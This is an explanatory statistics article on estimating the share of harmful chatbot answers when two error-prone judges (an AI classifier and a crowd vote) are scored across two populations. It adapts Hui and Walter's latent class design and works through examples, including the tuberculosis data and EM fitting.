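# Estimating harm rates from two imperfect judges without a gold standard: the two-population latent class design

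## Measuring a harm rate with judges that make mistakes

The two-population latent class design is a statistical method for estimating how common a condition is, and how often two imperfect tests for it are wrong, without a perfect test to check them against. Hui and Walter published it in 1980 for medical diagnosis. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two groups, where the disease is more common in one group than in the other. Under certain assumptions, the pattern of results is enough to estimate the error rates of both tests and the disease rate in each group. Developers of AI systems now face the same problem, because they often use one AI model to judge whether another's outputs are harmful, and the judging model also makes mistakes.

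A developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers to a certain set of requests is harmful. She has 1,000 answers and two judges: an AI model that classifies each answer using a fixed prompt, and a vote among crowd workers. Each judge flags an answer as harmful or clears it as harmless. She has no *gold standard*, meaning a labelling procedure that she can treat as free of error. The *harm rate*, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of outputs in a population that are truly harmful. A *population* is any defined set of outputs with its own harm rate, such as one model's answers to one kind of prompt.

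Two probabilities describe how good a judge is. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge flags an output that is truly harmful, and *specificity* is the probability that it clears an output that is truly harmless. A common summary of the two is the *Youden index*, J, which Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, traces to a 1950 article by W. J. Youden:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information.

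Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers are harmful and the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful answers and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, 140 in all. The developer therefore estimates a harm rate of 14%, when the true rate is 5%.

### The flag rate and its correction

The same sum, written for any judge, is

flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

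False alarms dominate when harm is rare because there are many more harmless outputs to misjudge. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares its AI judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The humans found 186 unsafe, and the judge flagged 183 of those. It also flagged 43 of the 314 that the humans called safe. If the human labels are right, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.984 and a specificity of 0.863, which most people would consider good. On a population with a harm rate of 2%, it would flag about 15% of outputs.

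The raw rate can be either too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above that threshold. The threshold for the *SARSteer* judge is about 89%, so its flag rate would overstate harm in most safety work.

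Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. One solves the equation for the harm rate:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the developer's case this gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.05, the correct harm rate. The denominator is the Youden index, J. The formula is undefined at J = 0, where the flag rate is the same whatever the harm rate and so can't be used to estimate it. When J is small but nonzero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

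Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a rapid HIV test that came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

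The correction therefore needs error rates, and the developer has none. She could borrow published ones, but a judge's accuracy may differ between the outputs used to validate it and the outputs she wants to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit four AI harm judges on outputs produced by attacks on chatbots. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation had reported high agreement with humans. The human labellers saw only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the judges did worse than they would have on an ordinary sample. The result is still evidence against relying on borrowed error rates.

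Sometimes the results show that borrowed error rates are wrong. If the developer used the *SARSteer* judge's rates and then saw 10% of her outputs flagged, the formula would return a harm rate of −4%. A specificity of 0.863 implies a flag rate of at least 13.7% on any population, so unless her sample is small, that specificity cannot be right for her outputs. But a wrong rate can also produce a plausible harm rate, and then she would not notice the error. The usual remedy, which requires trustworthy labels, is to estimate the error rates from a sample labelled by humans, as Lee and colleagues do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with several competing estimators.

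### Two judges on one population

With a second judge the developer can count how often the two verdicts coincide. Suppose each judge flags 20% of the answers and both flag the same 10%:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Judge A clears | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

To estimate error rates from this table, she needs a model of how the verdicts arise. A *latent class model* assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden (latent) classes, here harmful and harmless, and that the class determines the probabilities of the verdicts. The simplest version also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among outputs with the same true status, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. If judge A misses a harmful answer, judge B is no more likely to miss it than any other harmful answer.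 The verdicts are still correlated across all outputs, because both judges respond to the harm.

Under conditional independence the probabilities multiply within each class. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity,

share flagged by both = harm rate × Se(A) × Se(B) + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B))

and the other three cells follow in the same way. The unknowns number five: the harm rate and two error rates for each judge. The table has four cells, but they must add up to 100%, so only three of them are free. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, do this bookkeeping for many designs. One judge on one population gives one free proportion for three unknowns, and two judges give three for five. Two unknowns too many remain.

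The shortage is easy to see in the example. Assume, to keep things simple, that the two judges are equally good and that both beat chance. Each row below then reproduces the table exactly, apart from rounding:

| Harm rate | Sensitivity of each judge | Specificity of each judge | Harmful answers that both judges clear, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.935 | 0.882 | fewer than 1 |
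| 20% | 0.690 | 0.922 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 100 |

At a harm rate of 10%, the 100 harmful answers per 1,000 account for 87 of the 100 double flags, and harmless answers that both judges wrongly flagged account for the other 13. At 20%, the 200 harmful answers account for 95 and the harmless ones for 5. Any harm rate from 8.6% to 40% fits the judges' flags, each with a different pair of error rates. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, it matters a good deal whether both judges miss almost none of the harmful answers or one in ten.

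Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* when unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The harm rate here is not identifiable. Scoring a million answers instead of a thousand would give more precise estimates of the 10, 10, 10 and 70 per cent, but every row above would still fit them.

Without the assumption of conditional independence, the table would also fit a harm rate of zero, if every flag were a false alarm and both judges often flagged the same harmless answers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies panels of AI raters whose errors may be related. It finds that without outside evidence on accuracy, the data can only narrow the answer to a range.

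### Agreement is a poor guide

The developer can't determine how accurate her two judges are from their agreement rate alone. They agree on 80% of the answers in every row of the table above, including the row in which each judge misses half of the harmful answers.

Agreement also goes up when judges make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the extreme case of two annotators who agree perfectly because they always choose the wrong one of two labels. AI judges are more likely to share a bias. *SARSteer* attributes many of its judge's false alarms to surface cues about the topic. Two judges that both react to an alarming topic would flag the same harmless answers, and their agreement would look like confirmation that those answers were harmful.

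Low agreement also does not prove that judges are bad. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what two judges with the same flag rates would reach by chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Walter and Irwig point out that kappa changes with prevalence even when the error rates stay fixed. For example, two judges who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and whose errors are unrelated, have a kappa of 0.64 when the harm rate is 50% but only 0.25 when it is 5%.

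Another shortcut is to treat one judge, usually the more expensive one, as always correct. If the developer does this with judge B, judge A appears to catch 10 of every 20 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 0.50, and to clear 70 of every 80 harmless ones, a specificity of 0.875. But if the true harm rate is 10%, judge A's sensitivity is 0.935. The estimate is too low because when B flags a harmless answer by mistake and A correctly clears it, A is counted as missing a harmful answer. Walter and Irwig note that treating a fallible test as error-free overstates the other test's errors. This holds when the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, treating one as correct can make the other look more accurate than it is.

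The FDA, the American regulator of medical tests, therefore advises companies not to use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they compare a test with a method that is not a reference standard. Its 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic studies recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. The arithmetic is the same, but these terms don't imply that the figures measure accuracy.

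### Closing the gap of two unknowns

One way to estimate the harm rate is to make an assumption about the judges' errors. Walter and Irwig collect several such assumptions from the medical literature, and these give very different harm rates for the developer's table. If neither judge ever flags a harmless answer, an assumption that Goldberg and Wittes made for cancer screening, the harm rate is 40%. If all four error rates are equal, as Chinn and Burney proposed, it is 11%, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.887 for both judges. If judge B is perfect, it is 20%. All three assumptions fit the data exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit equally well and yield very different error rates, and it recommends reporting results under a range of models.

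The other way is to collect more verdicts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) sets out the model for many raters that most later work on crowd labelling builds on. In one of its data sets, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. In the model, every patient has a true category that nobody observes, each category has its own prevalence, and each rater has their own error rates. To fit the model, one starts with a guess at each patient's true category, computes the raters' error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

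Once the error rates are known, the model also gives the probability that each item is harmful, which can contradict the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that applies directly to harm. The harm rate is 20%. Two weak judges, with sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.65 and specificities of 0.60 and 0.70, flag an answer, and a better one, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, clears it. The majority vote is that the answer is harmful, but the probability that it is harmful is 11%, because the two weak judges raise many false alarms and the better one seldom misses real harm.

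With only two judges and one population, the same procedure would still produce a harm rate, but the result would depend on the provisional guess it started from, because many sets of values fit the data equally well. Three judges whose errors are unrelated provide seven free proportions, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Hui and Walter kept to two judges and got the missing information from a second population with a different harm rate.

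## How a second population makes the error rates estimable

The developer now collects a second set of answers from the same chatbot, this time to requests that people wrote in order to provoke harmful output. She runs the same two judges on them:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 35.8% | 8.7% | 44.5% |
| Judge A clears | 8.7% | 46.8% | 55.5% |
| Total | 44.5% | 55.5% | 100% |

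In the first population each judge flagged 20% of the answers, and both flagged the same 10%. If the judges are equally good, any harm rate from 8.6% to 40% fits those figures, each with its own pair of error rates. But each pair of error rates also implies something about the second table. Take the harm rate of 20%, which goes with a sensitivity of 0.690 and a specificity of 0.922. Judges with those error rates would flag 44.5% of a population only if 60% of it were harmful, and both of them would then flag 28.8% of it. She observed 35.8%, which rules out the 20%. The other candidates give:

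| Harm rate in the first population | Harm rate this implies in the second | Predicted share that both judges flag in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 36.6% | 37.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 28.8% |
| 40% | 89% | 22.2% |

Only the 10% row predicts the second table correctly, so the harm rates are 10% and 40%. This comparison still assumes that the two judges are equally good, but the general solution doesn't.

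### The assumptions, and why counting isn't enough

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, consider two tests that researchers give to every person in samples from two populations. Translated to judges, their model needs four things:

- Conditional independence, which the one-population model also assumed.
- Constant accuracy. Each judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both populations.
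- Unequal harm rates.
- One judge that the developer knows to be better than chance, meaning that its Youden index J is above 0.

The two populations can be parts of a larger one. Hui and Walter suggest dividing it by sex or age group. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, instead split the examples by whether a classifier scores them above a threshold. Either group may contain both true positives and true negatives, as long as the proportions differ between the groups.

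With one population, the developer had three free proportions and five unknowns: the harm rate, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. The second population's table adds three free proportions but only one unknown, its own harm rate, because each judge's sensitivity and specificity are assumed to be the same in both populations. That gives her six proportions for six unknowns. If the judges' accuracy could differ between populations, each new population would add five unknowns but only three proportions, and the shortfall would grow.

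By the same count, one judge is never enough, however many populations she rates. Each population adds one observed flag rate and one unknown harm rate. The judge's two error rates are also unknown, so there are always two more unknowns than observed rates.

Having at least as many proportions as unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns are identifiable. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, note that many people believe it does, although Goodman disproved this in 1974. Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, describe his counterexample, which has four yes/no variables and three hidden classes. The data have 15 free proportions, and the model has only 14 parameters. But the tables that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent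 directions, one fewer than the number of parameters, so infinitely many parameter sets fit the same table.

The two-population design can fail even though it has six equations for six unknowns. If the two harm rates are equal, the second table has the same expected proportions as the first, so it adds no new equations. We have to solve the equations to find out when the design works.

### Solving for the harm rates

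The two populations have harm rates θ1 and θ2, with a difference of δ = θ2 − θ1. The two judges have Youden indices JA and JB. The solution below is equivalent to Hui and Walter's formulas, but the steps are easier to follow.

The first step uses only the flag rates. A judge's false-alarm rate is 1 minus its specificity, and the flag-rate equation can be rearranged as

flag rate in population g = false-alarm rate + θg × J

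The false-alarm rate is the same in both populations, so it cancels when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. Let dA and dB be the amounts by which the two judges' flag rates rise from population 1 to population 2. Then

dA = JA × δ  and  dB = JB × δ

The ratio dB/dA equals JB/JA, so the developer learns which judge is better and by how much. She can't learn this from one population. Hanada and Futami construct an example in which each of two annotators flags half of the items and both flag 31%. Even if the true rate is known to be 50%, these figures fix only the product of the two annotators' J values, at 0.24. The first annotator could have a J of 0.96 and the second 0.25, or the reverse, or anything between.

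The second step uses the agreement between the judges. The *covariance* of their verdicts is the share of outputs that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if the verdicts were unrelated, which is the product of the two flag rates. Under conditional independence the verdicts go together only because both follow the true status, and the covariance in population g is

Cg = θg(1 − θg) × JA × JB

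The factor θg(1 − θg) is largest when half of the outputs are harmful. It is zero when none or all are harmful, because there is then no variation in true status for the judges to detect.

The third step gets rid of the judges. Since dA × dB = JA × JB × δ², dividing a covariance by dA × dB cancels both Youden indices and leaves only harm rates:

C1 / (dA × dB) = θ1(1 − θ1) / δ²

The same holds for population 2. The difference θ2(1 − θ2) − θ1(1 − θ1) factorises into δ(1 − θ1 − θ2), so

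r = (C2 − C1) / (dA × dB) = (1 − θ1 − θ2) / δ

The developer can compute r from her tables. The equation for r gives the sum of the harm rates, θ1 + θ2 = 1 − rδ, and by definition their difference is δ. Hence

θ1 = (1 − (1 + r)δ) / 2  and  θ2 = (1 + (1 − r)δ) / 2

Only δ is still missing. Putting this expression for θ1 into the equation for C1 gives it:

1/δ² = (1 + r)² + 4C1 / (dA × dB)

Judge A's Youden index, JA, is dA/δ. Its false-alarm rate is its flag rate in population 1 minus θ1 × JA, and its sensitivity is the false-alarm rate plus JA. Judge B's values are calculated the same way.

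In the developer's case, both judges' flag rates rise from 0.200 in the first population to 0.445 in the second, so dA = dB = 0.245 and their product is 0.06. The covariances are C1 = 0.10 − 0.20² = 0.06 and C2 = 0.358 − 0.445² = 0.16. Then r = 0.10/0.06 = 1.67 and 1/δ² = 7.11 + 4 = 11.11, so δ = 0.30. The harm rates are 10% and 40%. Each judge has a J of 0.816, a false-alarm rate of 0.118 and a sensitivity of 0.935, as the comparison of tables suggested.

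### The mirror solution

The last equation gives δ², so δ could be 0.30 or −0.30. The negative root gives harm rates of 90% and 60%, and judges that each have a sensitivity of 0.118 and a specificity of 0.065. This *mirror solution* swaps the names of the two classes, so harmless outputs are classed as harmful and judges that were usually right become usually wrong. It fits both tables exactly as well as the first solution, and more data would not distinguish the two solutions.

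*A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* describes the choice in medical terms. A positive result is a sign of disease if the tests are generally good, but a sign of health if they are all catastrophically poor, and the results can't show which is the case.

Hui and Walter exclude the mirror solution by requiring the established test to have a J above 0, which they consider reasonable for any test of practical value. Only one judge has to meet this requirement. Once the developer knows that JA is positive, she can tell from the sign of dA which population has more harm, and then from the sign of dB whether judge B is better or worse than chance.

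The rule also requires less than it may seem to. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated verdicts from one language model, notes that J above 0 only means that the model accepts true positives more often than true negatives. A judge that flags 40% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones has a J of 0.3, so it meets this condition. Its verdicts are informative, but it would fail the stricter requirement that each error rate be below one half, because it misses 60% of harmful outputs. The condition is easy to check for most AI judges. A developer who can't tell whether her harm rate is 10% or 90% should be able to find out by reading twenty answers.

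### The tuberculosis data

Hui and Walter illustrated the method with two tuberculosis tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One sample came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| | School district: Tine positive | School district: Tine negative | Sanatorium: Tine positive | Sanatorium: Tine negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
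| Mantoux positive | 14 | 4 | 887 | 31 |
| Mantoux negative | 9 | 528 | 37 | 367 |

The school sample has 555 people and the sanatorium sample has 1,322. The samples came from separate studies, and Hui and Walter reclassified the school results by the sanatorium study's criteria. They note that the criteria affect the error rates, so without this step it would have been hard to defend the assumption that each test is equally accurate in both samples.

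The Mantoux test was positive for 18 of 555 people in the school district (0.0324) and 918 of 1,322 in the sanatorium (0.6944). The Tine test was positive for 23 (0.0414) and 924 (0.6989). With Mantoux as judge A and Tine as judge B,

dA = 0.6944 − 0.0324 = 0.6620

dB = 0.6989 − 0.0414 = 0.6575

C1 = 14/555 − 0.0324 × 0.0414 = 0.0239

C2 = 887/1,322 − 0.6944 × 0.6989 = 0.1856

The product dA × dB is 0.4352, so r = 0.1617/0.4352 = 0.3716. Then

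1/δ² = 1.3716² + 4 × 0.0239/0.4352 = 2.10

and δ = 0.690. The two prevalences, which correspond to harm rates, are

θ1 = (1 − 1.3716 × 0.690)/2 = 0.0268

θ2 = (1 + 0.6284 × 0.690)/2 = 0.7168

About 3% of the school sample had tuberculosis, then, and 72% of the sanatorium sample. Dividing dA and dB by δ gives Youden indices of 0.959 for Mantoux and 0.953 for Tine, and the error rates follow:

| | Mantoux | Tine |
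|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 0.0067 | 0.0159 |
| False negative rate (1 − sensitivity) | 0.0339 | 0.0312 |

These six estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, but the perfect fit is not evidence that the assumptions hold. The model is *saturated*, meaning it has as many parameters as the data have free proportions, and a saturated model normally fits any data. As Hanada and Futami remark, no free proportions are left to test the assumptions.

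Hui and Walter therefore looked for outside evidence. The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by a positive bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.04% of these patients and the Tine test missed 3.31%, while the two-population model had estimated 3.39% and 3.12%. Both differences are smaller than one standard error. This is good agreement, but it directly checks only two of the six estimates, leaving out the false positive rates and the prevalences. The 362 patients also come from the same published study as the second population, so they provide weaker support than patients from a new hospital would have.

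Mantoux and Tine are an odd choice of tests. Hui and Walter say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests on the arm, and for both the examiner looks for a hardened patch above a certain size after 48 hours. A patient whose skin reacts weakly could easily be negative on both.

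The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the two tests miss patients independently. They imply that about 948 people in the sanatorium sample had tuberculosis and that only one of them tested negative on both tests, since the chance of both missing a patient is 0.0339 × 0.0312, or roughly one in a thousand. According to the model, the other 366 people with two negative results were healthy. If the tests tended to miss the same patients, some of those 366 had the disease, and we could not tell from the eight counts. The culture results are somewhat reassuring. Shared misses would usually make the model's false negative rates too low, and those rates are not clearly lower than the ones measured directly.

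The example is also an easy one, since a simpler method gives similar estimates. Greenberg and Jekel had already suggested estimating a new test's false positive rate where disease is rare and its false negative rate where disease is common, treating the standard test as correct. Hui and Walter tried this on the same data and got 0.0168 and 0.0338 for the Tine test, close to the 0.0159 and 0.0312 from their own method. They concluded that the simpler method is adequate when prevalences are as extreme as these.

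Treating judge B as correct in the developer's second population would not be adequate, because it would put judge A's miss rate at 8.7/44.5, or 20%, when it is really 6.5%. The two-population design doesn't require populations of chatbot answers that are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless, which may be hard to find.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the design to machine-learning classifiers on public data sets with known labels, so the estimates can be checked against the true values. For a data set on income, the two classifiers were a logistic regression and a random forest, trained on different columns of the data, and the two populations were 10,771 women and 21,790 men. The estimates were close to the true values for some parameters. On a breast cancer data set, the true prevalence lay outside the estimated interval in both populations. These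 mixed results show that the method doesn't always do as well as it did in the tuberculosis example, where everything agreed.

### The geometry

A picture shows more clearly than the algebra why the design works. A table of two judges' verdicts has three free numbers, so we can draw it as a point in three-dimensional space. All possible tables fill a tetrahedron. In an *independent table*, the share of items that both judges flag equals the product of their flag rates. Inside the tetrahedron, the independent tables form a curved surface that Fienberg and colleagues call the surface of independence.

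If every output were harmless, the judges' false alarms would be unrelated by conditional independence, so the developer's table would lie on the surface. The table would also lie on the surface if every output were harmful. A real population mixes harmless and harmful outputs, so its table is a weighted average of these two tables and lies on the straight line between the "all harmless" and "all harmful" points. The harm rate is the fraction of the way along that line from the harmless end, so a population with a 10% harm rate is a tenth of the way along.

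With one population, the developer has only one point and has to guess which line passes through it. Fienberg and colleagues note that the lines joining pairs of points on the surface fill the whole tetrahedron. Every possible table therefore fits the model, and infinitely many of these lines pass through the point for a typical table.

Two populations give two points. Constant accuracy means that both lie on the same line, and two points determine a line. All that remains is to find its ends, which are the places where it meets the surface. Let t measure the position along the line, with the first population at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. At position t each of the developer's judges has a flag rate of 0.2 + 0.245t, and the share that both flag is 0.10 + 0.258t. The table there is independent when

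0.10 + 0.258t = (0.2 + 0.245t)²

This quadratic equation has two solutions, t = −1/3 and t = 3. At t = −1/3 the flag rate is 0.118, the judges' false-alarm rate. At t = 3 it is 0.935, their sensitivity. The first population is 1/3 of a unit from the harmless end of a line that is 10/3 units long, so its harm rate is 10%. The second is 4/3 of a unit from that end, so its harm rate is 40%. The geometry doesn't determine which end is the harmful one, so there is also a mirror solution with the ends swapped.

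The line can have at most two such ends. *How do correlations shape the landscape of information?* (2023) gives the general result that a straight line meets this surface in at most two points, unless it lies entirely in the surface.

The picture also shows what each assumption contributes. Without constant accuracy, each population would have its own line, so the two points could not be used to locate a single one. If only conditional independence is dropped, the two points still determine the line, but its ends no longer have to lie on the surface. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* describes this model as a mixture of two components with no restriction on either, which is why the data give only a range. In the developer's example, the harmless end could be anywhere between the first population's point and the boundary of the tetrahedron, and the harmful end could be anywhere beyond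 the second population's point. Her first harm rate could then be anything from 0% to 28%, and her second anything from 33% to 100%.

### Population membership as a third judge

Medical researchers often add a third judge instead of a second population. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, had only one population and therefore used three tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) presents both designs as ways to get enough information to estimate the error rates.

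They are close to being the same design. The developer can pool her two sets of answers and add a third "verdict" that flags every answer from population 2 and clears every answer from population 1. This verdict is a poor one because it doesn't depend on the answer's content, but it is still informative because harmful answers are more common in population 2. If she pools equal numbers from each population, 80% of all harmful answers come from population 2 and 60% of all harmless ones come from population 1. Membership therefore has a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.6 and a J of 0.4. Similarly, being in the sanatorium sample was a test for tuberculosis with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.59.

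Population membership can count as a third judge with unrelated errors only if it does not help predict what judge A or judge B will do once the true status is known. Judge A, for example, must be as likely to flag a harmful answer from population 1 as one from population 2, and the same must hold for harmless answers. This is the assumption of constant accuracy. The design's two main assumptions, constant accuracy and unrelated errors between judges A and B, are therefore equivalent to a single assumption that the errors of all three judges are unrelated.

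The number of free proportions also matches the number of unknowns. The pooled table has eight cells and therefore seven free proportions, and three judges on one population have seven unknowns. One of the seven proportions is the share of answers from population 2, which the developer chose herself. Setting that share aside removes one proportion and one unknown, leaving six of each.

Because of this equivalence, results about three judges carry over to the two-population design. Fienberg and colleagues confirm that a model with three yes/no variables and two hidden classes is identifiable, so the count is correct in this case. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) traces the general result for three variables to Kruskal. The result holds only up to a relabelling of the classes. With two classes, the two possible labellings give the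 solution and its mirror.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the three-test case, which show how the estimates depend on the associations between pairs of tests and among all three. With the population label as the third test, dA and dB correspond to the pairwise associations between each judge and the label, and the change in covariance from C1 to C2 corresponds to the association among all three. The paper also notes that the estimators have no basis when conditional independence fails, as it does here if a judge's accuracy differs between the populations.

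### Where the solution breaks down

Hanada and Futami measure how firmly the data pin down the unknowns with a Jacobian determinant. It describes how the six observed proportions respond to small changes in the six unknowns. If it is zero, some combination of changes in the unknowns leaves the proportions as they were, at least to a first approximation. For this design the determinant is

JA² × JB² × δ²

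It is zero when the harm rates are equal, or when either judge has a J of zero.

If the harm rates are equal, both populations have the same table. The two points in the tetrahedron coincide and no longer determine a line, and population membership, treated as a third judge, gives no information about harm. The developer again has only three independent proportions to work with, and collecting more answers would not add another. She might notice this from the flag rates, which are the same in both populations although the judges still agree more often than chance.

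The data look different when a judge is uninformative. If judge B flags 20% of everything at random, its flag rate is 20% in both populations and its verdicts are unrelated to judge A's, so dB, C1 and C2 are all zero. The "all harmless" and "all harmful" tables then have the same flag rate for judge B. The line between them lies entirely within the surface of independence, so every point on it could be an end. The developer is left with only judge A's flag rates, which may differ between the populations, but one judge's flag rates are never enough to estimate its error rates.

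Hui and Walter note that sometimes no set of values satisfies all the equations. For example, judge B's flag rate may be the same in both populations while judge A's rises, which under the model implies that B is uninformative, yet B's verdicts may be clearly correlated with A's, which implies that B is informative. In other samples the formulas return a negative error rate or the square root of a negative number. Hui and Walter's remedy is to search numerically for the best-fitting values between 0 and 1. These failures can occur by chance in a small sample, but in a large one they suggest that an assumption is wrong, and a saturated model provides few other ways to detect that.

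More often the harm rates are close but not equal, and the formulas return an answer that looks normal. Lewis and Torgerson caution that the design can perform very poorly in this situation. Suppose the developer's second population had been much like her first, with each judge flagging 210 of 1,000 answers instead of 200. The formulas would give harm rates of 40% and 42% if both judges flagged 105 of the same answers, but 14% and 16% if they flagged 109 of the same answers.

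## Fitting the model and the sample sizes it needs

The developer is about to replace her chatbot with a newer model, and she wants to know how much of its output is harmful. She sends requests from the same source to both models and collects 2,000 answers from each. The older model's harm rate is 20% and the newer one's is 4%. Judge A, the AI judge, has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. Judge B, the crowd vote, has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. The developer knows none of these six values. If the design's assumptions hold, her tables will on average look like this:

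| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 50 | 114 | 63 | 1,773 |
| Older model | 240 | 180 | 88 | 1,492 |

For example, the newer model gives 80 harmful answers, and both judges flag 80 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 47.6 of them. Both also flag 1,920 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 2.9 of the harmless answers, for a total of about 50.

From these counts, the closed-form solution gives harm rates of 3.97% and 20.0%, sensitivities of 0.848 and 0.700, and specificities of 0.950 and 0.970. These differ slightly from the true values because the counts were rounded. Judge A's flag rate alone would have understated the improvement, because it falls by about three fifths, from 21% to 8.2%, while the true harm rate falls by four fifths.

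A real sample will differ from these averages, so the developer needs a fitting method that can handle awkward counts. She also needs to know how far chance could have moved the estimates.

### Maximum likelihood

The *likelihood* of a set of parameter values is the probability that those values would produce the observed tables. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that make it as high as possible. In practice one works with its logarithm, which apart from a constant is

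log-likelihood = sum over the eight cells of (count × log of the cell's probability under the model)

The tables are most probable when each cell's probability equals its observed proportion. The closed-form solution makes them equal, so it is also the maximum likelihood estimate, provided that all its values lie between 0 and 1.

Sometimes the closed-form estimates fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the older model's harm rate were only 6%. Its expected counts, in the same order, would be 74, 122, 66 and 1,738, but the developer might by chance observe 74, 110, 60 and 1,756. With the newer model's table unchanged, the closed form then gives sensitivities of 1.11 and 1.13, so the developer has to use Hui and Walter's numerical search between 0 and 1 instead.

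Here the search stops at the edge of that range. It estimates both sensitivities as exactly 1 and the harm rates as 2.3% and 3.5%, when the true rates are 4% and 6%. The fitted tables differ from the observed ones by fewer than three answers in every cell, so the developer would see no sign of trouble in the fit. A sensitivity of exactly 1 is a warning that her data barely constrain it, not evidence that the judge never misses harm.

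### Expectation-maximisation

Any general optimiser can do the search, but expectation-maximisation (EM), the iterative procedure Dawid and Skene used on their anaesthetist data, is easier to follow.

Suppose the developer starts with harm rates of 10% for the newer model and 30% for the older one, and gives both judges a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. In the expectation step, she calculates the probability that an answer in each cell is harmful. A newer-model answer has probability 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.016 of being harmful and flagged only by judge A, and probability 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.081 of being harmless and flagged only by judge A. An answer in that cell is therefore harmful with probability 0.016/0.097, or 16.5%, so 18.8 of the cell's 114 answers count as harmful. Across all cells, 83 newer answers and 378 older ones count as harmful.

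In the maximisation step, she treats these fractional counts as if they were real labels. The newer model's harm rate becomes 83/2,000. Judge A flagged 372 of the 461 answers that count as harmful, so its sensitivity becomes 0.807. She then repeats the expectation step with the new values.

| | Starting guess | After one round | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, newer model | 10% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
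| Harm rate, older model | 30% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Specificity of A | 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.80 | 0.702 | 0.700 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.967 | 0.970 |

No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood, but progress is often slow in later rounds. If her starting values make the judges worse than chance, the algorithm can settle on the mirror solution. It is sensible to run it from several starting points and check that the runs reach the same estimates.

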